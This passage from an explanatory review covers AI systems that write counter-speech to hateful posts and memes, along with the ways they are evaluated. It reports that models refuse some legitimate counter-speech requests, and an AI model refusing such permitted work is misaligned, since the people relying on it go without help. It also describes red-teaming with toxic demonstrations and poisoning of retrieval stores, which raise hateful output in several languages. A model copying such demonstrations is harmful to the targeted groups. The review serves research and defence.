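| InternVL3, MAMI | 67.5 → 75.3 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.30 → 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, Hateful Memes | 75.9 → 80.3 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, MAMI | 86.3 → 89.1 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.47 → 0.69 |

Eight demonstrations improved every score in the table. The similarity score for InternVL3's interventions more than doubled, while its detection and explanations improved much less. The smaller gain in explanations suggests that the demonstrations did not mainly help the model understand the memes.

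The intervention scores also appear to be incomplete, covering only the hateful memes that each model recognised. InternVL3's score covers 348 of the 485 hateful memes in the Hateful Memes test set with no demonstrations, but only 252 with eight. With eight demonstrations, its interventions came closer to the references, but it wrote none for almost half of the memes that needed one. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 376 to 409 memes.

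False alarms are also a problem, because the model writes a confident rebuke of a harmless meme. Rizwan and colleagues compared each explanation with the intervention that followed it. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the two matched more closely for false alarms than for correctly flagged memes, so a consistent justification does not indicate a correct verdict. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a possible remedy for detection systems, in which a model is trained on background knowledge, explanation and verdict in separate stages.

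PEST is cheap to run. Each meme costs about $0.004 and takes six or seven seconds, not counting the cost of training the small models and annotating the store. Only the captioning model has to run alongside GPT-4o, and it needs about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. Rizwan and colleagues call the framework "low-resource". It does need few example interventions and little computing power, but it also needs many labelled memes, with 10,000 in the MAMI store alone.

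### Why smaller models beat GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the best of the three large models at detection and explanation but came last on interventions. InternVL3 reached 0.78 on Hateful Memes, and Pixtral, an open model with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.85 on MAMI.

The most likely reason is that the open models copied the demonstrations more closely. InternVL3's interventions tend to use words such as "restricted", "inappropriate" and "offend", which are typical of the MemeSense references, while GPT-4o's tend to use "promote", "understanding" and "avoid". The data show only that the open models' more negative tone is closer to the references, though Rizwan and colleagues infer from it that these models "better combat" hateful posts. Someone about to share the dinghy meme might respond better to an appeal for understanding than to a notice that the content is restricted.

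GPT-4o failed to match a style that it had originally produced itself. It wrote the references in MemeSense, PaliGemma learned from them, and PaliGemma's interventions then served as GPT-4o's demonstrations. The style seems to have come from the prompt for the references, which cast GPT-4o as a content moderator. With PEST's prompt, GPT-4o kept more of its usual style.

Training to follow instructions may explain why. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) compared Idefics2 on image captioning before and after such training. The trained version did much better without demonstrations, but it gained less from them and ended up worse than the original when both were given them. GPT-4o may likewise rely less on demonstrations because it already responds in a set way, though nobody has tested this for interventions.

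The human ratings don't settle which interventions are better, because Rizwan and colleagues asked the raters to judge semantic similarity, not whether a message would dissuade anyone. Two experts rated 100 interventions from GPT-4o and InternVL3 on a ten-point scale. Rescaled to 0–1, their average ratings on Hateful Memes were 0.66 for InternVL3 and 0.58 for GPT-4o. This gap of 0.08 is much smaller than the 0.21 gap in the automatic scores, which suggests that the automatic measure exaggerates differences in wording. On MAMI the two gaps were closer, at about 0.13 and 0.15.

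Rizwan and colleagues also checked the output with Perspective API, an automatic tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Average scores were between 0.07 and 0.16 for interventions and between 0.15 and 0.29 for explanations. They count scores up to 0.3 as non-toxic and conclude that the texts are suitable for live use. But individual texts could still be toxic when the average is low, and a polite message that accuses someone unfairly would also get a low score.

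### How much of the gain is imitation?

PEST's ablation gives the clearest evidence. Rizwan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with eight demonstrations on Hateful Memes, removing parts of the text that the small models had written. The table shows how much similarity fell compared with the full system.

| What the demonstrations contained | Explanation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −29% | −28% |
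| Explanations only | 0% | −28% |
| Interventions only | −42% | −3% |
| None of these | −34% | −29% |
| (No demonstrations) | −19% | −26% |

Eight similar memes with correct labels did not improve the interventions unless the memes came with interventions written for them. Explanations of why those memes were hateful did not help either. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that no single small model can replace the full set, which is true of the whole task. For each kind of text, though, examples of that kind alone recovered nearly all of the score.

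Some of this is legitimate learning. PEST prompts the model for an "intervention in 30 words" without defining an intervention or specifying whom it should address, so a model without demonstrations has to guess. A clearer instruction might supply some of the information that the demonstrations do. The interventions in the demonstrations may also contain arguments that suit similar memes, and the ablation can't separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of the phrasing.

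Research on other tasks mostly suggests that models learn format from demonstrations. dos Santos and colleagues blacked out the images in the demonstrations but left the captions, and most of the seven models they tested did about as well as before. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, gave models demonstrations from a different dataset for the same type of task, and found that adding more demonstrations helped little and sometimes hurt performance. They suggest that OpenFlamingo, which Adak and colleagues also tried, may have learned only formatting.

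Learned vectors show a similar pattern. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) replaces demonstrations with two vectors added to the model's input instead of to every layer. On Idefics2, this beat the LIVE vectors in all three tests of image questions and captions, with a sixteenth of the parameters. One vector mostly made the same change for every prompt and set the format of the answer. Without it, the model often ranked the right answer first but almost never gave it. The other vector helped the model use evidence from each image, so the effect was not limited to format.

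*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) calls it "contested" whether vision-language models in general really learn from the images in demonstrations, but cites evidence that they can pick up some unfamiliar tasks this way. PEST's gains in detection also can't come from copying the wording of interventions.

For interventions, imitation of style probably accounts for most of the measured gain. Researchers could easily test how much by scoring one fixed sentence, such as "This meme should not be posted publicly because it is offensive and inappropriate", against every reference in MemeSense and PEST. Because the sentence contains no information about any particular meme, its similarity to the references would show how much of the score a system can get without understanding the meme.

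## Can these systems produce hateful or biased text themselves?

Yes, but how often depends on the model, the language and the examples in the prompt. Models from 2024 and later seldom write openly hateful replies when given an ordinary English prompt. One model did so more than half the time when given hateful examples in Chinese or Tamil. Subtler failures, such as a courteous reply that accepts a stereotype, are harder to count because toxicity classifiers tend to miss them.

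### Five ways a reply can do harm

A reply can fail without containing a slur. The examples below answer the invented post that calls the Syrian families in a building thieves.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the post | "You're right to be careful about who you rent to." |
| Insulting its author | "Only an idiot would write this." |
| Repeating the stereotype while rebutting it | "Not all Syrian families steal." |
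| Defending one group by demeaning another | "They work hard, unlike the other migrants on this street." |
| Serving some groups worse | A specific answer about Syrian families, but only "Please be kind" when the post is about Roma families |

A biased reply like "Not all Syrian families steal" is probably the easiest kind to write by accident, because it is well meant but suggests that many of them do. Testers can't detect uneven service from a single reply, so they have to compare replies to similar posts about different groups.

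### Replies without demonstrations

Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, tested four model families: GPT-2, DialoGPT (trained on Reddit conversations), FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They used hateful posts from *CONAN*, Multitarget-CONAN and the Reddit and Gab datasets. On scales from 0 to 1, one classifier estimated whether each reply was counter-speech and another estimated its toxicity. In the table, the counter-speech column gives the range across the four datasets for the largest version of each model. ChatGPT came in one size. For the other three, the toxicity columns run from the smallest version to the largest, which had at most about 760 million parameters.

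| Model | Counter-speech | Toxicity, Multitarget-CONAN | Toxicity, *CONAN* | Toxicity, Gab | Toxicity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.28–0.48 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.16 |
| DialoGPT | 0.07–0.15 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.26–0.41 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85–0.95 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

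Saha and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises with model size. That holds fairly well for GPT-2 but not for FLAN-T5. The larger GPT-2 models were also slightly worse at counter-speech. DialoGPT hardly ever produced counter-speech on Gab and Reddit, which may be why it looks safest there, since irrelevant remarks are rarely toxic.

They also tried to steer the type of reply by supplying its first few words. They wrote some openings by hand and took others from existing counter-speech, choosing either the most frequent openings or typical ones from clusters of similar replies. Handwritten openings worked best for denouncing, facts and humour. For ChatGPT, frequent openings such as "I am a Christian" raised the share of replies classified as affiliation from 2–7 percent to 51–54 percent, largely because they made the model claim an identity.

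Saha and colleagues don't report toxicity for each kind of opening, but their examples include some bad failures. When GPT-2 was steered towards affiliation in answer to a racist post, it wrote as a Muslim who complained about disrespect from Black people. When it was steered towards denouncing a post that demeaned disabled people, it wrote about how hard disabled people are to help.

Newer models produce less hateful text. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Command R7B and Llama 3.1 70B on Multitarget-CONAN and on 2,000 real tweets about women and immigrants. A hate classifier flagged between 0.12 and 5.61 percent of the replies, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Command R7B had the highest rate, which fell to 2.22 percent when it was asked to write as a compassionate charity worker.

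Many of the flagged replies seemed to be false alarms, because they repeated part of the post to reject it. Others were real failures. When a tweet contained a gendered slur, Command R7B sometimes answered as if it were the victim. An earlier study by Piot and Parapar used the same classifier and found that some models, particularly Llama 2 and Mistral, often wrote hateful replies, though some of those may also have been false alarms of this kind.

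### Hateful demonstrations in five languages

In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic demonstrations affect models' replies. They gave six models a hateful statement in English, Singlish (a Singaporean creole based on English), Chinese, Malay or Tamil and asked for the next line of the conversation. The prompt did not ask for counter-speech, and it contained either no demonstrations or two deliberately toxic ones. GPT-4o mini labelled a reply as hateful if it contained or promoted toxic language about a protected group, and its labels agreed with human judgements on 93 percent of 400 sampled items. The table shows the percentage of hateful replies with and without the demonstrations.

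| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.3 → 8.8 | 0.1 → 26.4 | 0.9 → 61.5 | 1.0 → 39.7 | 0.1 → 58.4 |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | 2.9 → 2.3 | 8.8 → 16.6 | 7.5 → 11.0 | 1.2 → 2.7 | 14.6 → 19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.4 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 10.5 | 9.7 → 10.6 | 7.9 → 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 → 0.1 | 2.4 → 5.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 → 3.7 | 0.7 → 3.9 | 1.6 → 14.3 | 1.9 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 14.4 |
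| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.5 |

SEA-LION and SeaLLM were built for Southeast Asian languages, yet they have some of the worst rates. Training a model to write Tamil is evidently not enough to keep its Tamil output civil. Rates are also high in Chinese, which has plenty of text, so a shortage of data can't explain every high rate.

GPT-4o mini looks almost immune, although it was judging its own replies. But with five toxic demonstrations, its rate reached 52 percent in Chinese, 35 percent in Tamil and 28 percent in Malay, compared with 3 percent in English. Hu and colleagues say the number of demonstrations did not change the overall pattern much, but it plainly did for this model. Some of the extra results also look unreliable. SEA-LION's rate in Chinese was 62 percent with two demonstrations, zero with three and 81 percent with five.

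One of the two toxic demonstrations agrees with the hateful statement, while the other defends the group by insulting the statement's author. A model that copied the second would write abusive counter-speech, which might not be labeled hateful because the label covers only attacks on protected groups.

All the demonstrations in this experiment were toxic, so it can't show how much good ones help. When Hengle and colleagues gave two models three demonstrations from their own dataset, toxicity barely changed, going from 0.321 to 0.299 for FLAN-T5 and from 0.038 to 0.043 for GPT-3.5. A model whose output is already civil has little room to improve, but bad examples can still make its output much more toxic.

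In a system that retrieves its demonstrations automatically, a hostile reply stored with a post about Muslims will mostly come up when someone attacks Muslims, so a test that averages over all groups could miss its effect. Anyone who can add replies to the store can also change what the model writes without modifying the model. Operators therefore need to review the stored replies as carefully as the prompt.

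### Do some groups get worse replies?

Hu and colleagues also gave the models hateful statements with the group left blank and asked them to fill in the blank from a list that included "I am not sure". GPT-4o mini chose a group for 3 percent of the English statements and 73 percent of the Tamil ones. Mistral chose a group for 18 percent in English and at least 93 percent in every other language, almost always a racial group. The sample prompt lists racial groups first, so Mistral may have chosen them partly because of their position. The test measures which groups a model associates with insults, not how well it defends them.

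These systems can also serve readers unequally. Ngueajio and colleagues found that expert replies in Multitarget-CONAN were written at about an American eighth-grade reading level, while most model replies required a college reading level. The model replies were also two to five times as long. Someone with little schooling, or who is still learning English, could find a reply written in their defence hard to follow.

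AI judges may not catch such differences. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, agreement between the judge and people was not consistently better or worse for any group. But agreement on whether replies to posts about women were suitable was worse than chance in all three test settings. Some groups had very few pairs, with only 16 for immigrants in one setting.

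### The hateful half of the data

A counter-speech dataset needs hateful posts as well as replies. The posts in the Reddit and Gab datasets are real, while those in *CONAN* and Multitarget-CONAN are synthetic, written by people or by a model for the purpose. Synthetic posts avoid republishing a real person's words and can fill gaps in coverage, but they may be milder than real abuse. In tests by Ngueajio and colleagues, only Command R7B refused any requests, and it did so only for real tweets, apparently because of explicit slurs.

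Even when a model writes the posts, people still have to read them. In the Malayalam project, reviewers read the pairs that ChatGPT wrote, including the many they discarded. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) limited exposure in their own study by using only volunteers and keeping each session to an hour, and they stayed in the room in case anyone became distressed.

Harassers could also use the ability to write realistic hateful posts. Hu and colleagues asked the same six models to turn hateful statements into engaging tweets, without showing them any examples. GPT-4o mini produced hateful tweets for 2 percent of the English requests and 45 percent of the Tamil ones. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 33 percent of the English requests and 75 percent of the Chinese ones.

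Released datasets carry a similar risk. Training on pairs of posts and replies teaches a model to answer hate, but someone could reverse each pair and train a model to write the hateful post. Bonaldi and colleagues planned to release their material for research purposes only, as did Damo and colleagues in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*. That condition may deter a university but not an anonymous user. Hu and colleagues print their toxic demonstrations in full, in all five languages, which helps researchers repeat the experiment but also helps anyone who wants to misuse the demonstrations.

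A stricter option is to withhold the text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, released toxicity scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets with record identifiers in place of the snippets. Researchers have to fetch the text from the original datasets, and some of it may have disappeared. This approach works for sharing scores, but researchers can't train a reply generator on identifiers alone.

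### Why toxicity filters make mistakes

The simplest defence is to score each reply with a toxicity classifier and block those that score above some threshold. These classifiers are trained on comments that people have labelled, and they tend to rely on surface features such as slurs, swearing and the names of groups. They can therefore miss a polite stereotype, which has few of these features. A classifier that reads the reply without the post also can't easily distinguish a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it from the attack itself.

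Three sentences and their toxicity scores in *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrate both errors. A sentence that calls neurodivergent people overly sensitive scored 0.14. One that rejects a stereotype about people with limb differences scored 0.25. The harmless statement that disabled people are not able-bodied scored 0.47. Any threshold low enough to block the first sentence would also block the other two.

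A strict filter could therefore make replies worse. It would tend to remove replies that name the group and answer the insult, and keep generic appeals for kindness. It would also allow politely worded false claims.

Google's Perspective API, the best-known classifier, is due to shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Rizwan and colleagues used the API to check PEST's output. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, stopped taking new access requests after February.

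Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They cite evidence that it labels counter-speech as hateful, misses implicit hate and flags African-American English too often. In one test it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 for toxicity and the same insult in English 0.97, so a filter set for English would have let the Hindi version through. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Published scores from different years are not comparable, and nobody will be able to reproduce them after the shutdown.

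The replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. Models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, which could allow quoting a slur to reject it, but the result then depends on who writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of open models.

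### Training with AI feedback

Another defence is to train the model to write less toxic replies in the first place. Hengle and colleagues did this with CoARL, which is based on FLAN-T5. They first trained the model to explain hateful statements, including the speaker's intent and the likely effect on the target group. Next they trained it to write replies with a given intent, such as denouncing or asking a question. In the last stage, three classifiers scored the model's replies, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The reward is

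r = ⅓ × [ (1 − PC) / 2 + AQ + (1 − T) ]

PC is the reply's stance towards the hateful statement, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). AQ is argument quality and T is toxicity, both from 0 to 1. A penalty also kept the model close to its earlier version.

Because the reward is an average, a stronger argument can make up for a more toxic tone. Suppose two replies both have a stance of −0.6. The first has an argument quality of 0.6 and a toxicity of 0.1, so its reward is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.77. The second has an argument quality of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.3, so its reward is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. The second reply gets the higher reward even though its toxicity score is three times as high. A hard limit on toxicity would prevent this, but it would bring back the filter's mistakes.

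CoARL's average toxicity was 0.067, compared with 0.101 without reinforcement learning and 0.107 when only the toxicity part of the reward was removed. Argument quality rose from 0.815 to 0.824 as toxicity fell. Learning to explain hateful statements also seems to have helped, since toxicity was 0.124 without that stage.

The result is partly circular, because Detoxify supplied both the toxicity reward and the final toxicity score. CoARL may have become less toxic, or it may have learned to avoid words that raise the Detoxify score. In the human evaluation, raters preferred CoARL to the version without reinforcement learning in 60 to 81 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. None of the five criteria covered offensiveness, so the ratings can't show which explanation is correct.

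### Refusals and bland replies

Safety measures can also make a model less useful for counter-speech, most obviously when it refuses to respond and leaves the post unanswered. Refusals seem to be uncommon in larger models. Muhammad and colleagues saw the smallest Llama model refuse about a tenth of the time. Ngueajio and colleagues found no refusals from GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, and a rate of at most 0.9 percent from Command R7B, though their search for common refusal phrases could have missed unusual ones.

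Blandness is harder to detect. In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that models' replies to offensive comments on news articles were more polite than people's but less novel and varied. Safety measures are one possible cause. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi and colleagues tested this with an early version of Mistral 7B that apparently had no safety training. They had it reply to 227 hateful messages from a white supremacist forum, with and without an instruction to be respectful and avoid harmful content.

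Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. Cogency, meaning the amount and soundness of the supporting arguments, averaged 3.04 with the safety instruction and 3.38 without it. Ratings for a suitable, polite style were almost the same, as were automatic safety scores (0.989 and 0.985). Replies written with the instruction used stock phrases such as "it is important to" and "let's embrace" more often, and tended to denounce the message without answering its argument.

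This experiment tested a short instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't show what safety training does. It also doesn't show that safeguards are unnecessary. Without the instruction, the same model gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 prompts designed to elicit them, and Bonaldi and colleagues do not recommend removing safeguards.

The loss of cogency also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the model had to answer the whole message, cogency was 2.78 with the safety instruction and 3.53 without it. When the prompt specified which stereotype to answer, the scores were 3.27 and 3.48, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the model exactly what to rebut may therefore prevent much of this loss.

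## What do automatic scores, human ratings and AI judges measure?

Automatic scores mostly measure how closely a reply resembles one that a person wrote earlier. Human ratings record what a few readers think of a reply, and AI judges estimate those ratings. The judges can often rank whole systems roughly correctly, but open models' ratings of single replies match experts' ratings poorly. Bonaldi and colleagues call all of these measures "intrinsic" because they assess the text in isolation. Their 2024 survey found only one study with an "extrinsic" measure, one of how a system performs in use, which was a questionnaire for charity staff who had tried a tool that suggests replies.

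### Scores that compare a reply with a reference

BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the share of the reply's single words that also appear in the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines them:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals exp(1 − reference length / reply length) when the reply is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise.

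ROUGE-L comes from text summarisation. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reply r and a reference g:

R = LCS(r, g) / length of g

P = LCS(r, g) / length of r

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

R is called recall and P precision, and some versions of the score use recall alone.

BERTScore compares token embeddings instead of looking for exact matches. It pairs each token in one text with the token in the other that has the most similar embedding, then averages the cosine similarities, so "theft" gets some credit for matching "stole". Embedding similarity, the measure used for MemeSense and PEST, is a single cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two whole texts.

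Novelty instead measures how much of a reply's wording does not occur in the training data, so a high score suggests that the model isn't copying. But nonsense can also score high, and the score means little for a model that wasn't trained on the task. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) points out that none of these scores takes the hateful post into account.

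In an invented example of what can go wrong, a post calls the Syrian families in a building thieves, and the reference reply is "There is no proof that these families stole anything."

| Reply | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are accusing whole families without naming a single theft." | "families" | 0.11 | 0 |
| "There is proof that these families stole everything." | "There is proof that these families stole" | 0.82 | 0.52 |

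The reply that agrees with the post has eight words, and seven of them appear in the same order in the nine-word reference. Its precision is 7/8 and its recall 7/9, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.82. The sound reply shares one word with the reference, so its precision is 1/10 and its recall 1/9. BERTScore would probably narrow the gap without closing it, since almost every word of the reply that agrees with the post has an exact match in the reference.

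The same kind of error can occur with real replies. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows two GPT-3.5 replies to an Islamophobic post. People gave a higher rating to the reply that answers the prejudice the post implies, but every similarity score tested favoured the other reply, which was closer to the reference.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, is 1 when two measures put the replies in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across the whole dataset, ROUGE-L's correlation with expert ratings was 0.20 for relevance, 0.35 for coherence and 0.20 for suitableness. The usual four-word version of BLEU had a slightly negative correlation with all three.

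Wording scores work better when all the replies come from one model that has learned to write like the references. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, collected 180 replies from ChatGPT, Vicuna (an early open chatbot) and a DialoGPT model fine-tuned on Multitarget-CONAN, which also supplied the references. For DialoGPT's replies alone, the correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.30 for ROUGE-L and 0.40 for BERTScore. For all three models together, the correlations fell to −0.09 and −0.10. The two chatbots did not write like the references, but people rated their replies higher, giving Vicuna 4.02 stars out of five on average and ChatGPT 4.36, compared with 2.04 for DialoGPT.

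So ROUGE-L can help a researcher choose between two versions of a fine-tuned model, but it is a poor way to compare fine-tuning with prompting. METEOR, a reference-based score that also gives credit for synonyms, did better, reaching 0.43 across the three models.

### When two measures rank systems in opposite orders

The 2025 shared task scored entries by their similarity to human-written references and with JudgeLM, the AI judge that HW-TSC used for its tournament. Lyu and colleagues report English results for the winning team, their own three entries and the references themselves.

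| English replies | JudgeLM | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Novelty | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 2523.0 | 19.0 | 70.8 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| HW-TSC, tournament | 2087.5 | 33.6 | 76.1 | 80.8 | 48.3 |
| HW-TSC, trained scorer | 1682.0 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 39.2 |
| HW-TSC, no reranking | 1635.0 | 40.4 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 38.2 |
| Human references | 1175.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 32.7 |

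JudgeLM ranks the winning team first and the human references last. ROUGE-L almost exactly reverses that ranking, and only the trained scorer and the version without reranking stay in the same order relative to each other. The references score 100 on ROUGE-L because they are compared with themselves, but the winner comes last on that metric even when the references are excluded. Novelty scores barely differ between entries.

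Ranking the entries by JudgeLM score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by length. The same is true in Italian and Spanish, where the winning replies average about 100 words and the references 35 to 37. In Basque, only one pair of entries is out of order. The winning Basque replies, which Bennie and colleagues selected with an AI judge, averaged 67.5 words against 26.5 for the references, and their ROUGE-L was only 8.2.

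Longer replies could actually be better, since they have room for more arguments. Each of these tables also has only five rows, three of them from one team. But other evidence suggests that JudgeLM overrates length. Zubiaga and colleagues found that when it disagreed with people, it tended to choose longer and more detailed replies, while people chose shorter and more direct ones. Organisers of a future task could check for this by setting a word limit or having people compare replies of similar length.

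Reversals like this make it easy to find a measure on which a new system scores best. *CrowdCounter* reports that no model led on all its automatic measures, and suggests choosing Llama for relevance and FLAN-T5 for language quality. A paper that reported only one of those measures could have named either model the best, depending on which measure it used.

### What people rate, and who the raters are

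Human rating has no standard method. The table compares four rating exercises from three studies. The agreement figures are based on different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Exercise | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSEval* | Five people with research experience in hate speech and counter-speech | Relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, suitableness from 1 to 3 | 0.47 in the first round, 0.68 in the second |
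| Jones and colleagues | Thirteen crowd workers who passed a test | Opposition, relatedness, specificity, toxicity, fluency and overall quality from 1 to 5 | From 0.35 for fluency to 0.68 for opposition |
| Zubiaga and colleagues, scales | Two annotators | Relatedness, specificity, richness, coherence, grammar and overall quality from 1 to 5 | 0.69 on average |
| Zubiaga and colleagues, pairs | Three annotators | Which of two replies would counter the post more effectively | 0.42 on *CONAN*, 0.58 on Multitarget-CONAN |

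The names of these qualities can be misleading. In *CSEval*, "coherence" means a reply contains specific, consistent arguments against the prejudice in the post, so a well-written appeal for kindness may not deserve a high score. "Suitableness" means someone could send the reply without editing it. This is probably the most useful of the four qualities for a charity, but the experts disagreed about it most.

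Rating replies on a scale takes only one rating per reply, but people use scales differently, and the middle values are hard to tell apart. Choosing the better of two replies is easier, but comparing n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per post. Zubiaga and colleagues compared nine sets of replies, which took 36 comparisons per post and 720 for 20 posts. A win also doesn't show that a reply is good, because the alternative may have been worse.

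The people who rate replies are rarely the people the replies are meant for. Four of the five experts in *CSEval* were men, and all five were between 20 and 30 years old. Jones and colleagues recruited thirteen crowd workers and used posts from a dataset about hatred of Muslims, Jews, disabled people and other groups. Ten of the workers were white, one had a disability, and none was Muslim or Jewish. Bonaldi and colleagues recommend recruiting more diverse raters, including people who identify with the likely readers, such as bystanders and those who post hateful content.

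Training can make raters more consistent without making them more representative. After the first round of rating for *CSEval*, the experts saw one another's scores and discussed the replies on which they differed by more than two points. They then agreed more on a new set of 1,000 replies. They had learned to apply the scale in the same way, but other readers might still score the replies differently. After that, each expert worked alone on a separate set, so most of the 7,926 model-written replies have ratings from only one expert.

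Human rating is also expensive. Jones and colleagues spent $1,830 on ratings for 180 replies. They paid OpenAI about $123 to generate all the ChatGPT replies and to have ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge the whole set.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

Suppose an expert and an AI judge each mark 100 replies as usable or not.

| | Judge: usable | Judge: not usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: usable** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
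| **Expert: not usable** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 replies, which sounds good. But both call 90 percent of replies usable, so they would often agree even if the judge were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both label a reply "usable" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both label it "not usable" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. A judge that labeled every reply "usable" would match the expert 90 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

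On a five-point scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement. Weighted kappa is stricter than a rank correlation because it penalizes differences in scores even when the order is the same. If an expert gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and an AI judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, Spearman's ρ is 1, although the two never give a reply the same score. A high rank correlation is enough for picking the best of several replies, but a rule such as "send anything that scores 4 or more" also needs the judge's scores to be close to the expert's.

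### Do AI judges agree with experts?

In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, from November 2026, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin tested 12 open models, with 7 billion to 141 billion parameters, against the expert ratings in *CSEval*. Each model scored up to 1,400 human-written replies on the four qualities using three kinds of prompt, for a total of 144 combinations of model, quality and prompt.

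The best weighted kappa was 0.19, for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Only 38 of the 144 combinations did better than random scoring plausibly could, and none of them was for suitableness. Rank correlations were higher, reaching 0.42 for Qwen on coherence and 0.43 for Mixtral 8×22B on aggressiveness, but the highest on suitableness was 0.05. Adding demonstrations or more detailed criteria did not reliably help.

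Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both versions of Command R gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 combinations. Alali and colleagues had allowed the models to output only a score, without written reasoning even in the chain-of-thought prompts, which may have held them back. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo and colleagues used three small models as judges and told them in capitals that they must use the full scale.

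The models also judged pairs of replies to the same post. The best kappa with the experts was 0.25, again for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Comparing the scores Qwen had given each reply separately gave a higher kappa, 0.35, even though judging pairs is supposed to be easier.

In these comparisons, the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On coherence, the kappa between OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B was 0.76, while the kappa between OLMo and the experts was 0.21. On suitableness, OLMo and Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.75, but OLMo's agreement with the experts was no better than chance. The models may share training data or tendencies that lead them to choose the same replies. The pattern was weaker when the models scored each reply separately, partly because many of them gave every reply the same score.

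Agreement between AI judges is poor evidence that they are right. Damo and colleagues also used two of their three judges to generate replies. They tried to compensate by adding the third judge and checking that the judges agreed, but their human ratings are better evidence for their findings than that check.

### How good are the expert labels?

Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. In the data that Alali and colleagues used, 95 percent of the human-written replies score 1 or 2 for coherence, and only 11 percent have the top score for suitableness. No reply scores 5 for relevance or coherence. Yet the *CSEval* paper gives two human-written replies as examples, both with the top score for suitableness, that score 4.1 and 5.0 for relevance and 4.0 and 5.0 for coherence. Neither paper explains the difference.

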